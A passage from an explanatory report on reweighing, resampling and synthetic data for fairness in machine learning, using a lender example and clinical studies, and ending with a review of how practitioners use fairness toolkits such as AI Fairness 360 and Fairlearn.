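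Chen and colleagues tried to avoid making any group worse off by applying the most effective method only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original model's decisions for everyone else. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, the favoured group lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The approach raises the same legal problem as separate group thresholds. It also slightly increases the number of approvals, which a lender with a fixed budget could not afford.

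### When a larger share is likely to help

Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, built a mathematical model of two groups that let them change one property of the data at a time. A group's share was one of six possible sources of unequal accuracy. The others were how widely its members vary, how common each label is within it, how strongly group and label go together, how similar the groups' rules for the label are, and how many records there are for each feature. The model is much simpler than real data, but it helps explain why the experiments disagree. If one of the other properties causes a gap in accuracy, changing the shares may do little to close it.

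In the lender's case, raising B's share of the training data is most likely to help if B has very few records and its members repay for different reasons from people in A. The model must also be able to represent that difference, and the features must contain some information about who in B will repay.

The source of the records matters as much as their number. New people from B should come from the lender's own market and have correct labels, since the hospital experiments show that a change of source can easily cancel the benefit of more data. Repeating the old records or giving them more weight helps less, though it can stop a model from relying on a misleading clue, as it did with the celebrity photos.

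Before paying for more data, the lender could train models on 25, 50 and 75 of its people from B, keep the records from A the same, and test each model on the remaining 25 from B. If accuracy on B is still rising at 75, more records will probably help. But with 25 test records and accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 8 points. The lender would have to repeat the test on many random splits, and even then it could be confident only about a large effect.

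## Does a model trained on altered data still fit the real population?

A model trained on altered data usually ranks people about as well as one trained on the original data, but its probabilities are often wrong for the real population. If the developer changed only the weight of each kind of record, a short calculation can correct the probabilities. That calculation can fail if the developer added synthetic records, and the developer then needs outcomes from real people to correct them.

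### Correcting the probabilities

Suppose the lender reweighs its training data so that each group has a 47% repayment rate, then trains a model that takes group as an input. Only 20% of group B repays in the real population, so the model's scores for B will be too high.

Bayes' rule shows by how much. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance, for example, means odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. For a person in group g with features x,

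odds of repaying = (frequency of x among g's good borrowers / frequency of x among g's bad borrowers) × base-rate odds of g

Reweighing gives every good borrower in B the same extra weight, so it doesn't change how common any feature is among them. The same goes for bad borrowers. The first factor is therefore the same in the training data as in reality, and only the base-rate odds differ. Dividing the real equation by the training equation gives the correction:

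corrected odds = predicted odds × (real base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

For an applicant from B with a score of 0.5, the calculation has three steps:

1. A score of 0.5 means predicted odds of 1.
2. B's base-rate odds are 0.25 in reality and 0.47 / 0.53, or 0.89, in the training data. The first divided by the second is 0.28.
3. The corrected odds are 0.28, which is a probability of 0.28 / 1.28, or 22%.

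For A, the real base-rate odds are 1, so the correction multiplies the odds by 1.13 and the same score means 53%.

| Score after reweighing | Real chance of repaying in A | Real chance of repaying in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 22% |
| 0.7 | 72% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 72% |

Machine-learning researchers have long known about this correction. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) describes a version of it and cites an equivalent one that Elkan derived in 2001. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends it for datasets that overrepresent a rare outcome, either because of how researchers recruited patients or because they later resampled the data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) applies it separately to each group, as in the table.

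The correction assumes that people with the same group and outcome have the same features in the file as in the population. If the good borrowers who now apply from group B are much younger than those in the file, the corrected probabilities will still be wrong.

The correction also assumes that the model distinguishes between the groups. In the earlier example, where the credit bureau missed late payments in A, a model that ignored group predicted a two-thirds chance of repayment for everyone with a clean record. The true rates for these people are 50% in A and 100% in B. But if half of each group repays in reality too, the correction multiplies the odds by 1 and changes nothing. The correction can work for a model that ignores group if good borrowers have the same features in both groups and bad borrowers do too. But the lender must still know each applicant's group to choose the right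 factor, so it loses the legal advantage of a model that doesn't use group.

Finally, the lender has to know the real base rates. It has seen only 100 people from B, so its estimate of B's base rate, 20%, could be off by 8 points. If the true rate were 12%, a score of 0.5 would mean a 13% chance of repaying, and if it were 28%, the same score would mean 30%.

### When the correction defeats the purpose

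A lender that reweighed its file to approve more people from group B will lose that effect if it corrects the scores and keeps the same cut-off. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, explain why for logistic regression, a common type of model that adds up weighted features to estimate the logarithm of the odds. If the model takes group as an input and there is enough data, reweighing only adds a constant to each group's log-odds. The correction subtracts that constant, which leaves the lender with the model it would have got from the original file.

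Whether this matters depends on why the lender changed the data and how it uses the scores. If it only wanted the algorithm to give more weight to a rare outcome, it loses nothing by correcting the scores. If it uses the scores to set interest rates or predict losses, it needs the real probabilities, whatever it thinks about past injustice. But if it wanted to change who gets a loan, it may prefer to make decisions with the uncorrected scores.

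In that case, a cut-off of 0.5 on the reweighed scores is equivalent to a threshold of 22% for B and 53% for A. The lender could train on the original file, apply those two thresholds openly, and approve roughly the same people. However, open group thresholds carry more legal risk.

Wrong labels need a different calculation. Suppose staff had recorded a random half of B's good borrowers as defaulters. At any given income, twice as many people from B would then repay as the file shows, so the lender should double the predicted probability. The odds formula wouldn't work, because the recorded defaulters would now include some good borrowers, which would change the distribution of features in that group.

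Uncorrected scores also cause harm that average accuracy can hide. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate, with accurate labels. In one combination, a condition affected 13.5% of a minority that made up a fifth of the population, and 10% of everyone else. Reweighing raised the share of the minority's cases that logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap between the groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three quarters of that came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would not have noticed that the minority's results had worsened.

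Five other types of model also missed more of the minority's cases. With a decision tree, the groups had almost equal miss rates before reweighing, and reweighing created a gap of more than four points.

The harm is greatest for small groups with high base rates, because reweighing moves every group toward the overall rate, which is always closer to the larger group's rate. The lender's small group, B, has the low base rate instead, and reweighing multiplies the odds by about 3.5 in B and 0.89 in A. Ionescu and colleagues also point out that higher scores can be a correction if the labels undercount a group's cases, as with postpartum depression, for which mothers from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened.

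### Balanced outcomes in clinical risk models

Medical researchers have studied most closely how altering training data distorts a model's predicted probabilities, although they usually balance labels rather than groups. Many conditions are rare, so developers often train risk models on equal numbers of patients with and without the condition.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) gave a widely discussed warning in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, about a fifth of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on three balanced versions, made by dropping benign cases, repeating malignant ones, or adding synthetic malignant ones. They then tested every model on unaltered records from 674 women.

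Balancing didn't improve the ranking. The chance that a model ranked a malignant tumour above a benign one was 79–80% in every version. But balancing made the predicted risks far too high. The calibration intercept, which is the amount to add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average, was close to zero for the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing, so the predicted odds were about four times too high.

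The odds formula predicts almost exactly this. The table compares its predictions with their results for the tumours and for simulated data, with the intercepts converted to odds.

| Data | Share with the condition | Predicted excess in the odds | Measured excess in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | 4.2 times | 3.7 to 4.5 times |
| Simulation | 30% | 2.3 times | At least 2.0 times |
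| Simulation | 10% | 9 times | At least 8 times |
| Simulation | 1% | 99 times | At least 90 times |

In the last row, a patient with a real risk of 1% would get a score of about 50%.

People balance labels partly because a model trained on data with few positive cases seems to miss most of them. With the original tumour data and a cut-off of 50%, the models detected only about 30% of malignant tumours, compared with about 70–75% after balancing. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues got a similar result by keeping the original model and lowering the cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. This left the predicted probabilities unchanged for doctors who might want a different cut-off.

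Later studies tested whether the warning applied to other kinds of model. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, tested six algorithms in simulations and found that balancing generally made predicted risks too high. Recalibrating the models corrected the average risk, but some predictions were still too extreme or too moderate. But balancing helped support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests rank cases by risk, and a few versions of these were also slightly better calibrated after recalibration. Random forests trained on repeated cases often stayed well calibrated in the simulations, but not when the researchers predicted deaths among real intensive-care patients.

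In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues derived a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models generally gave better probabilities than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test on real patients. The researchers used ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the balance of outcomes changed. The models typically lost one percentage point or less in how well they ranked patients, but their predicted probabilities generally got worse. In a survey where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, one type of model ranked people equally well after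 most of the healthy people were dropped from its training data, but its predicted odds were about 30 times too high. The researchers tested only data with equal numbers of each outcome, so milder changes might do less harm.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, partly disagrees. Across five public datasets and two types of model built from many decision trees, adding synthetic cases raised the average gap between predicted and observed rates only slightly, from 5.2 to 6.1 percentage points, and the models ranked cases slightly better. Dropping records raised the gap to 18.6 points. Most of the extreme increases came from a dataset with 34 positive cases, where balancing by dropping records left only about 50 for training.

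Tree models may be less sensitive to added records because they can split the data so finely that each original record affects only a small region. That would explain Liu's result, but altered data can still increase their error. Andersen and colleagues' tree model predicted death from sepsis using only age, sex and the number of episodes. Its mean squared error rose from 0.067 to about 0.225, whether they dropped, repeated or synthesised records. With so few features, many patients look identical, so the model can't separate them.

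Some researchers still see a use for balancing. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* found that it helped models catch more cases but made them overestimate risk, and argued that this may be acceptable when doctors only need to sort patients into high and low risk. This is reasonable if nobody will read the scores as probabilities, but moving the risk cut-off is usually simpler.

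The scores from a model trained on altered data can be badly misleading if someone reads them as real-world risks. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* describes a suicide model whose developers gave each person who had died 124 times the weight of each person who had not. If a model fits such data well, a person with a real risk of 1% gets a score of 56%.

### Synthetic records

Reweighing changes how much real people count, while synthetic data add people who don't exist. The best-known method is SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique. If the lender applied it to the good borrowers from B, it would work like this:

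1. Pick one of them, say a 40-year-old with an income of $30,000.
2. Find the five others with the most similar features and choose one at random, say a 30-year-old with an income of $40,000.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.3.
4. Create a new good borrower three tenths of the way from the first person to the second, aged 37 with an income of $33,000.
5. Repeat until there are enough.

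The new records aren't exact copies, but each one lies between two real records. If none of the 20 good borrowers from B is over 60, none of the synthetic ones will be either. Categories can't be blended this way, since there is no value three tenths of the way from renting to owning a home, so developers have to round or use a modified version of SMOTE. Standard SMOTE also balances labels without regard to group. In the lender's full file, the nearest neighbours of a good borrower from B might be from A, and the new record would blend the two.

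Fair-SMOTE, by Chakraborty and colleagues, gives every combination of group and label the same number of records. It fills the smaller combinations with synthetic records, each built from an existing record and two of its near neighbours. It also trains a model and removes any record whose prediction changes when the person's protected attribute is switched, on the theory that the labels of these records may reflect discrimination. To bring all four of the lender's combinations up to 450 records, Fair-SMOTE would have to create 430 good borrowers and 370 bad borrowers from B. About 96% of B's good borrowers in the training data would then be synthetic, all derived from the same 20 people.

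Generative models learn to produce whole records. A generative adversarial network trains two models together, one that turns random numbers into records and another that classifies records as real or synthetic. Training adjusts the first model until the second often misclassifies records. A variational autoencoder compresses each real record into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the record from them. To create a new record, the developer draws numbers at random and feeds them through the rebuilding step. CTGAN and TVAE adapt these two methods, respectively, to tables of data.

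These models can capture more complicated patterns than SMOTE, but they can also produce records that no real person could have. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (2024) gives the example of a diabetes patient who is recorded as obese but has a body mass index below 18, which is underweight. It proposes that medical experts set limits on the generator and filter what it produces. Five health experts helped design the screens for this, but the study didn't test whether the filtered records led to a better model.

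Synthetic records can also break the odds correction. SMOTE changes how common each feature is among people with the same group and outcome, so the two sides of the equation no longer share a first factor. Liu found that the correction repaired models trained on fewer records but not those trained with SMOTE. Recalibration with held-out real records worked, reducing the average gap from 6.1 points to between 2.1 and 2.5.

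### Can synthetic records replace collected ones?

A generator trained only on the lender's file has no information about B beyond the records of those 100 people. Its synthetic records may still help by smoothing out random variation in the sample, but only if its assumptions about people who fall between the recorded ones are right. A newly collected record can add a case missing from the file, such as a good borrower with an unusual job. A generator trained on outside data could also add information, though the result would depend on how well the outside population resembled B.

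Synthetic records made with SMOTE gave worse results than copies of real records in some clinical experiments but not others. In Andersen and colleagues' diabetes survey, one model ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 84% of the time when trained on the original data. That fell to 82% with repeated cases and to 73% with SMOTE. In data on deaths from heart disease, logistic regression scored 73% with the original data and with repeated cases, but 62% with SMOTE. In Liu's experiments, SMOTE did slightly better than copying. Both studies balanced outcomes, and neither compared synthetic records with newly collected ones or reported results for small demographic groups.

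Tan and colleagues name synthetic records and data from outside sources as a hospital's two main options for getting more data, but they tested only outside data. Adding more patients from the same hospital generally helped, but even that was usually not the best addition for every ethnic group. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule such as "two synthetic records are worth one real one", and a developer has to compare the options on the data at hand.

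To do this, the lender could set aside 20 people from B for testing and split the other 80 in half. It would train one model on all 80 and another on one half plus 40 synthetic records generated from that half, using the same records from A for both. If the second model did as well as the first over many random splits, synthetic records would be a plausible substitute for real ones, at least at that scale. With so few people, the test would detect only a large difference.

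Synthetic records in tables can also contain artefacts that reveal them as synthetic, as P15's photos did. Suppose real applicants round their incomes to the nearest thousand, while SMOTE produces figures such as $33,127. If the lender creates synthetic good borrowers but no bad ones, an unrounded income becomes a sign of a good borrower. Real applicants from B will have rounded incomes, so the model will give them lower scores than they deserve.

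A developer can look for artefacts in synthetic records by training a second model to distinguish them from real records with the same group and label. If the second model can do this reliably on new records, the main model could use the same artefacts. If it can't, this shows only that there are no obvious artefacts. Tan and colleagues calculated similarity scores with such a classifier, but the scores didn't predict whether adding records would help.

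### Testing on real people

As with repeated records, the lender should split off its test data before it generates synthetic records. Otherwise, SMOTE could add to the training data a synthetic borrower halfway between two people in the test data. Recalibration also needs real records that are in neither the training data nor the final test data, which is a serious problem when a group has only 100 records.

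The test data should also keep the real base rates. If the lender tested its earlier model, which approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones, on data where half of B repays, 80% of the people it approved from B would be good borrowers, compared with 50% of those it would approve from B in the real population. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, so a developer could use a balanced test set to report error rates but not the reliability of approvals.

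Results for each group need a margin of error. If a model is right about 90% of 50 people from B, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042

and a 95% interval extends about twice that far, or 8 points either way. A more exact method, which allows for the fact that accuracy can't exceed 100%, gives a range from 79% to 96%. If the same model were right about 95% of a large sample from A, the lender couldn't tell whether it treated the groups differently.

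The error rates are even less certain because each is calculated from only some of those people. About 10 of the 50 would be good borrowers. If the model approved eight of them, the true approval rate for good borrowers could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. To measure a rate of about 80% to within 5 points, the lender would need about 250 good borrowers from B, which would require a random test sample of about 1,250 people from the group.

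Published clinical tests sometimes include very few cases. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study at one hospital in Vietnam, reports that its random forest identified 84.6% of the patients who died. That was 11 of the 13 deaths in the test set, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 58%. The study reports wide intervals for this reason. It also found that its models overestimated risk after heavy balancing.

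Wrong average probabilities are much easier to detect than small differences in accuracy. If a model trained on reweighed data gave those 50 people from B an average score of 40%, the lender would expect 20 of them to repay. Only about 10 actually would, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. So a lender with too few records to measure B's error rates well can still check whether its scores for B are far too high.

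With little data, it should also keep the repair simple. Adjusting a group's average requires estimating only one number, while fitting a flexible recalibration curve requires many outcomes across the range of scores. A curve fitted to everyone together will mostly reflect group A, just as the curve in the hospital experiments probably reflected mostly white patients.

### Fairness in another place or year

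Even a well-tested model may treat groups differently when the population changes. Asiaee and Aryan studied the case in which only base rates change, by different amounts in each group, while the features of good borrowers and of bad borrowers stay the same within each group. They prove that a fixed model's true and false positive rates within each group then stay the same, so if its error rates were equal across both groups, they remain equal.

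Demographic parity is less stable, because a group's approval rate depends on its base rate:

approval rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose the share of B who would repay rises from 20% to 30%. The lender's model, which approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, will approve 38% of B instead of 32%. The share of approved people from B who repay will rise from 50% to 63%. A model of this kind that satisfied demographic parity would continue to satisfy it only if both groups' base rates changed by the same number of percentage points. In general, a useful model can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates only if the changes offset each other exactly.

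The lender can use the same equation to estimate a new base rate before any new loans come due. If the model now approves 38% of B, the lender can subtract the false positive rate from that figure and divide by the difference between the true and false positive rates, which gives (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 30%. Asiaee and Aryan use related methods to estimate base rates from unlabelled data, correct the probabilities, and choose new thresholds for each group. On a version of UCI Adult with altered base rates, these methods cut the gap in approval rates from 18.9 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%.

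The changes in the experiment came from resampling the data so that the assumption held. The experiment is therefore a good check of the mathematics but gives little evidence of how often real populations change in this way. On artificial data, equalising approval rates also widened the gap in error rates from about 3 to 15 points, and setting thresholds without correcting the probabilities worked almost as well.

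Real populations often differ in more than their base rates. In Ding and colleagues' census data, a model could become more or less fair when moved to another state, with no clear pattern, although fairness was fairly stable from year to year. In Weng and colleagues' X-ray experiments, the gap between men and women in how well the model detected collapsed lung depended on which collection the test images came from. A change in base rates alone can't explain this, because it wouldn't alter how well a fixed model ranks the patients within each sex. A lender that opens branches in a new region should therefore test its model there, even if the model satisfied every fairness measure in the original region.

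After release, the lender needs to keep checking real outcomes for each group. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* did this for a model in use at a group of New York hospitals. The researchers compared ways of correcting the model's probabilities, and logistic recalibration worked best. This method adjusts both the average prediction and how extreme the predictions are, and it improved calibration overall and across patient groups. They studied only one health system and didn't compare recalibration with retraining the model.

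A hospital can eventually find out whether most of its patients were malnourished, whatever the model predicted, but the lender can't check its scores for the people from B it would normally reject unless it approves a few applicants at random, as the micro-lender in Kozodoi and colleagues' study did.

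## Do fairness toolkits help practitioners choose?

A fairness toolkit is a software library that measures group differences in a model and offers methods to reduce them. A developer can use one to run many of the checks described so far in a few lines of code, and some evidence suggests that toolkits lead people to look for unfairness when they otherwise wouldn't. They help much less with deciding what the training data should look like, mainly because they start from a finished dataset and don't take in any description of the population the model will be used on.

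### What the toolkits contain

Three of the best-known toolkits are AI Fairness 360, from IBM; Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and is now a community project; and Aequitas, from the University of Chicago. All three are open source. Das and colleagues list the mitigation methods in each, and the table shows those that change the training data.

| Toolkit | Methods that change the training data | Methods that balance it |
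|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Reweighing and three methods that transform the data | Reweighing |
| Fairlearn | One method that removes correlations between group and other features | None |
| Aequitas | None | None |

The other methods in AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn constrain the model during training or adjust its decisions afterwards. The entry for Aequitas may be out of date, because *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper on Aequitas and counts the toolkit among those that include mitigation methods.

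Reweighing doesn't change each group's share of the data, so nothing in the table would raise group B's share of the lender's data to 30% or 50%. EthicML, a smaller library for researchers, can repeat records, but the lender could do that just as easily with ordinary data software.

Das and colleagues describe a project on police use of force in which the developer gave AI Fairness 360 a table of records and named the column to predict and the column for ethnicity, which had only two values. The developer also specified which label was favourable and which ethnicity value marked the privileged group. After adding a model's predictions, the developer could get error rates for each group, and differences and ratios between the groups. Fairlearn and Aequitas need much the same information.

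None of this describes the population the system will be used on. The developer has to know which group each person belongs to, and the software treats the recorded labels as correct. IBM advises people to use its toolkit only to allocate resources or assess risk, and only with well-defined protected attributes, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022).

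In the police project, the developer reweighed the training data and then measured the difference in base rates on the same data again. Reweighing makes this difference zero by construction, so the check could not fail. It confirmed that the software worked, but gave no information about the model's decisions or the people the police deal with.

### What a toolkit would show the lender

Suppose the lender uses a toolkit to test its earlier model, which approves 80% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in each group. The table shows the results for group A and for group B with three versions of the file. In the first version, B's records are accurate. In the second, staff have recorded a random half of B's good borrowers as defaulters. In the third, an earlier model has filtered B's applicants, so 40% of the people from B in the file repaid. In all three cases, 20% of B would repay in the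 population of use.

| Measure | Group A | B, accurate file | B, wrong labels | B, filtered file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| Good borrowers approved | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bad borrowers approved | 20% | 20% | 27% | 20% |
| Approved people who repay | 80% | 50% | 25% | 73% |

With the accurate file, the toolkit correctly describes how the model treats each group.

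The wrong labels make the model seem too generous to B. Out of 100 people from B, the file lists 90 as defaulters, but 10 of those 90 repaid. The model approves 16 of the 80 real defaulters and eight of the 10 mislabelled borrowers, so it appears to approve 24 of 90 defaulters, or 27%. A developer who used the toolkit to equalise the error rates would then make it harder for people from B to get loans, although the model already treats the groups alike.

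In the filtered file, B's approval rate is 88% of A's, but in the population it would be 64%. If the lender had decided that anything above 80% was acceptable, the model would pass when tested on the file even though its ratio in the population would be too low.

A toolkit also couldn't detect that B's share of the file is too small, because it doesn't have each group's share of the population. If the lender had repeated each record from B nine times before loading the file, the toolkit would count 900 people in each group. If the file had no column for a third group, C, the results would not include C.

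### Checks that would not otherwise happen

The best evidence that toolkits prompt new checks comes from *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), an interview study of 30 practitioners. Twenty had already used Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, and the other 10 had no practical experience with fairness methods. Those 10 first worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and worked on a similar task, predicting how much people would use medical services.

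During the first task, participants did not spontaneously consider whether the model would be fair. During the second, they discussed unfair outputs, compared fairness measures with each other and with accuracy, and considered remedies. One said the tutorial "made me realize that it's not only about the dataset". This correction is useful because some participants had taken the popular advice to put data first so seriously that they overlooked how a model's design can also cause unfairness.

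The toolkits may not account for all of the improvement. The interviewers also asked about possible harms, and one participant said that the whole discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. Nobody did both tasks without a tutorial, so the study can't separate the effect of the toolkit from the effect of spending an hour or two talking about harm. The improvement was also limited to fairness in the model's outputs. Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits made people more or less likely to consider other harms.

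People seem to act on what toolkits show them. In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson and colleagues (2021) gave 20 practitioners a simulated scenario in which they used toolkits to make critical decisions. The toolkits strongly influenced those decisions, but the researchers thought the design and presentation of results needed much improvement, and they wrote a rubric for judging future toolkits. According to Deng and colleagues, the participants reviewed results the researchers had prepared. The study is therefore better evidence that people respond to toolkit results than that they would choose the right things to measure.

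Many people also want to learn from toolkits. In a survey by Deng and colleagues, between 21 and 56 practitioners answered each question. Of 39 who gave reasons for exploring a toolkit, 32 wanted to learn about fairness concepts and terms. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness. For some of the others, a toolkit's documentation may be the only guidance available, so gaps in it matter more.

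### Fitting the problem to the toolkit

Deng and colleagues also watched 11 practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work use toolkits for the first time. Before the session, each explored about 650 records from Portuguese secondary schools and built a model to help decide which students needed tutoring. They then spent half an hour exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, picked one, and tried to write code with it while thinking aloud.

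Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to predicting a category when they saw that the toolkits supported this better. Only two participants objected to changing the problem in this way, and one said that it "should not be dependent on the functionality of the toolkits".

Replacing a grade with "pass" or "fail" changes the label. It requires a pass mark, and the choice of mark determines each group's base rate. If a third of one group and a tenth of another score just below the mark, lowering it slightly to include them will change the gap between the groups' pass rates by more than 20 percentage points. The software can therefore influence what the model learns before anyone has measured fairness.

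Seven participants tried to make their models fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex. None of them considered whether other features might reveal the same information, as they did in Kamiran and Calders' data. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through what a particular measure or sensitive feature would imply for these students.

The time limit probably encouraged copying, but 14 of the 24 people who answered a survey question about this said they would also look for the fastest available solution at work.

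One participant wanted to ask the dataset's creators how they had collected it, a question a toolkit can't answer. Deng and colleagues conclude that toolkits offer little support when people explore data and define the problem. They suggest adding tools for exploring data and instructions for writing datasheets, documents that record how a dataset was made.

Michelle Lee and Jatinder Singh, who both worked on that study, had already looked for gaps between toolkits and practitioners' needs in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021). They compared six toolkits and ran focus groups, interviews and a survey. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, practitioners needed toolkits that fitted into their existing work, and they struggled to find the guidance they needed most. Ten of Deng and colleagues' 11 participants likewise said they would need a toolkit to fit easily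 into their workflow. These are good reasons to make toolkits easier to use, but one that fits easily can still be run on the wrong data.

In Balayn and colleagues' interviews, 12 of the 30 participants applied every fairness measure in the toolkits without considering what it meant, and accepted the model if it met thresholds they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the 10 people with no fairness experience did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced. One participant complained that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

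When the interviewers asked about the limits of fairness measures and mitigation methods, only 20% of participants mentioned that the population might change. That is low for a well-known problem, which about a third of Pant and colleagues' participants raised. It doesn't prove that toolkits make people forget the problem, because there is no comparable figure for people who had never seen a toolkit.

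Even experienced users tend to use a small part of a toolkit. *Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners* (Pandey, 2022), a bachelor's thesis that seems to draw on the same interviews, reports on 10 people who had worked with Fairlearn. Six said they would use its measures, and between them they mentioned five of the 17 it had at the time. These were approval rates, error rates and the demographic parity gap, all of which describe a model's outputs. Five said they would use one of its mitigation methods.

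### Toolkits in real projects

Published code gives some idea of what people do outside interviews, when no researcher has asked them to consider fairness. For *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2025 and found 1,096 projects that seemed to use a fairness toolkit. About half were teaching materials or code for reproducing research papers. The researchers classified 31 as practical machine-learning projects and kept 20 after removing duplicates and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation.

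The 20 projects called toolkit functions 106 times. Of these calls, 99 measured or displayed unfairness and seven applied a method to reduce it. Three of the seven acted during training and four adjusted the model's outputs, so none changed the training data.

Cannavale and colleagues describe the usual pattern as "set-and-forget". Developers added fairness checks early and rarely changed them. They added mitigation methods later, and these did not last long. The researchers warn that early checks can create false confidence, because a model's fairness can change as its population changes.

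The warning is sensible, but these projects are weak evidence of neglect. Judging by the dates of their first and last changes, 17 of the 20 lasted less than six months, which left little time to revise anything. The study gives a median lifespan of about 620 days for measurement code. Only one project has a history that long, so the figure presumably combines uses of the same code in different projects. Two have what looks like a university course code in their names. Five forecast stock prices, air quality or energy use, so they don't appear to score people.

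Das and colleagues used looser criteria, covered more libraries, and found 204 projects. About 71% were for learning or exploration. Among the 60 with a practical purpose, 11 used resampling, which the researchers define to include reweighing. The same number used fairness constraints during training. The resampling result conflicts with the other study's finding that no project used a toolkit to change its data, probably because the two teams selected projects differently.

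Developers can balance their data without a fairness toolkit, so neither count measures how common balancing is. None of the projects Das and colleagues studied used EthicML's function for repeating records.

The same study analysed 4,212 posts from the pages where people discuss problems with these libraries. A third were about using datasets with the libraries, such as what to do when one causes an error, so they don't show that toolkits make people think about their data. Another fifth asked for opinions, often about which kinds of unfairness to look for or which measure to use. Some people therefore want help with choosing, and they ask other users and the toolkit's developers for it.

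Making fairness toolkits simpler may not be enough to get more people to use them. For *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), Voria, Lambiase and colleagues surveyed 181 people who worked with software and tested which factors were associated with using the toolkits. People were more likely to intend to use one if they expected it to be effective, and habit was the strongest predictor of actual use. Ease of use, other people's opinions and support from the organisation had no statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

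That result seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' interviews, where people asked for quick tutorials and complained about lack of time. One explanation is that people who find a toolkit easy also tend to expect it to be useful, so the two are hard to separate in a survey. People who use a tool often will naturally say that using it has become a habit, so the finding about habit is less informative than it sounds. People can also expect a toolkit to be useful, or use it out of habit, without having chosen a suitable measure or having data that fit the population.

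### What a toolkit would need

Simson and colleagues tested whether developers could rely on one mitigation method across different datasets. They applied seven methods to 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, repeated each test on five random splits, and compared the results with an ordinary model. No method was consistently best, and many of the changes in fairness or accuracy were tiny. The results depended on properties of the data, such as how well the other features predicted a person's group. The study suggests that a toolkit can't safely offer one default method for everyone, but it gives no direct evidence about balancing the data, because none of the seven methods does this.

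Trying every method on the lender's file would also mean judging every method by that file. To handle a mismatch between the file and the population of use, a toolkit would first need a description of that population, with each group's share and, if possible, its base rate. The lender would enter 70% and 30%, along with the source and date of those figures. The software could then show that B is underrepresented, calculate the weights, and report the effective sample size. A lender with branches in several regions would need to enter several populations.

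The toolkit should also show how many different people each result is based on. If a developer repeats records or adds synthetic ones, the count for B should stay at 100. A margin of error for each group would make it harder to mistake a few lucky predictions for an improvement. The toolkit could also exclude a smaller gap in reweighed training data from the evidence that a model is fair.

Label errors and hidden filters are harder to address because software can't detect them from the data file alone. A toolkit could prompt users to record who measured the outcomes and how people came to be included in the data, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. It could then show how the results would change under different assumptions. The calculation behind the table above is simple enough to automate. A lender that saw how wrong labels could turn equal error rates into 20% and 27% might check some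 of B's payment histories before changing the model.

A toolkit should show the lender three balancing options side by side, rather than a single button: population shares, equal group sizes and equal base rates. For each option, it should show the number of records used and the effect on predicted probabilities. The comparison should include the original data, because the best choice may be to leave the mix unchanged and correct the label.

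More prompts won't help if people ignore them. Balayn and colleagues note that practitioners don't always seem to consider Fairlearn's existing warnings. Cannavale and colleagues suggest running fairness checks automatically whenever developers update a system, and tracking the results over time. This would suit busy teams and might build the habit that Voria and colleagues found important. But an automatic check that compares new data with old population figures would repeat the same mistake every time, so someone needs to confirm those figures after a set date.

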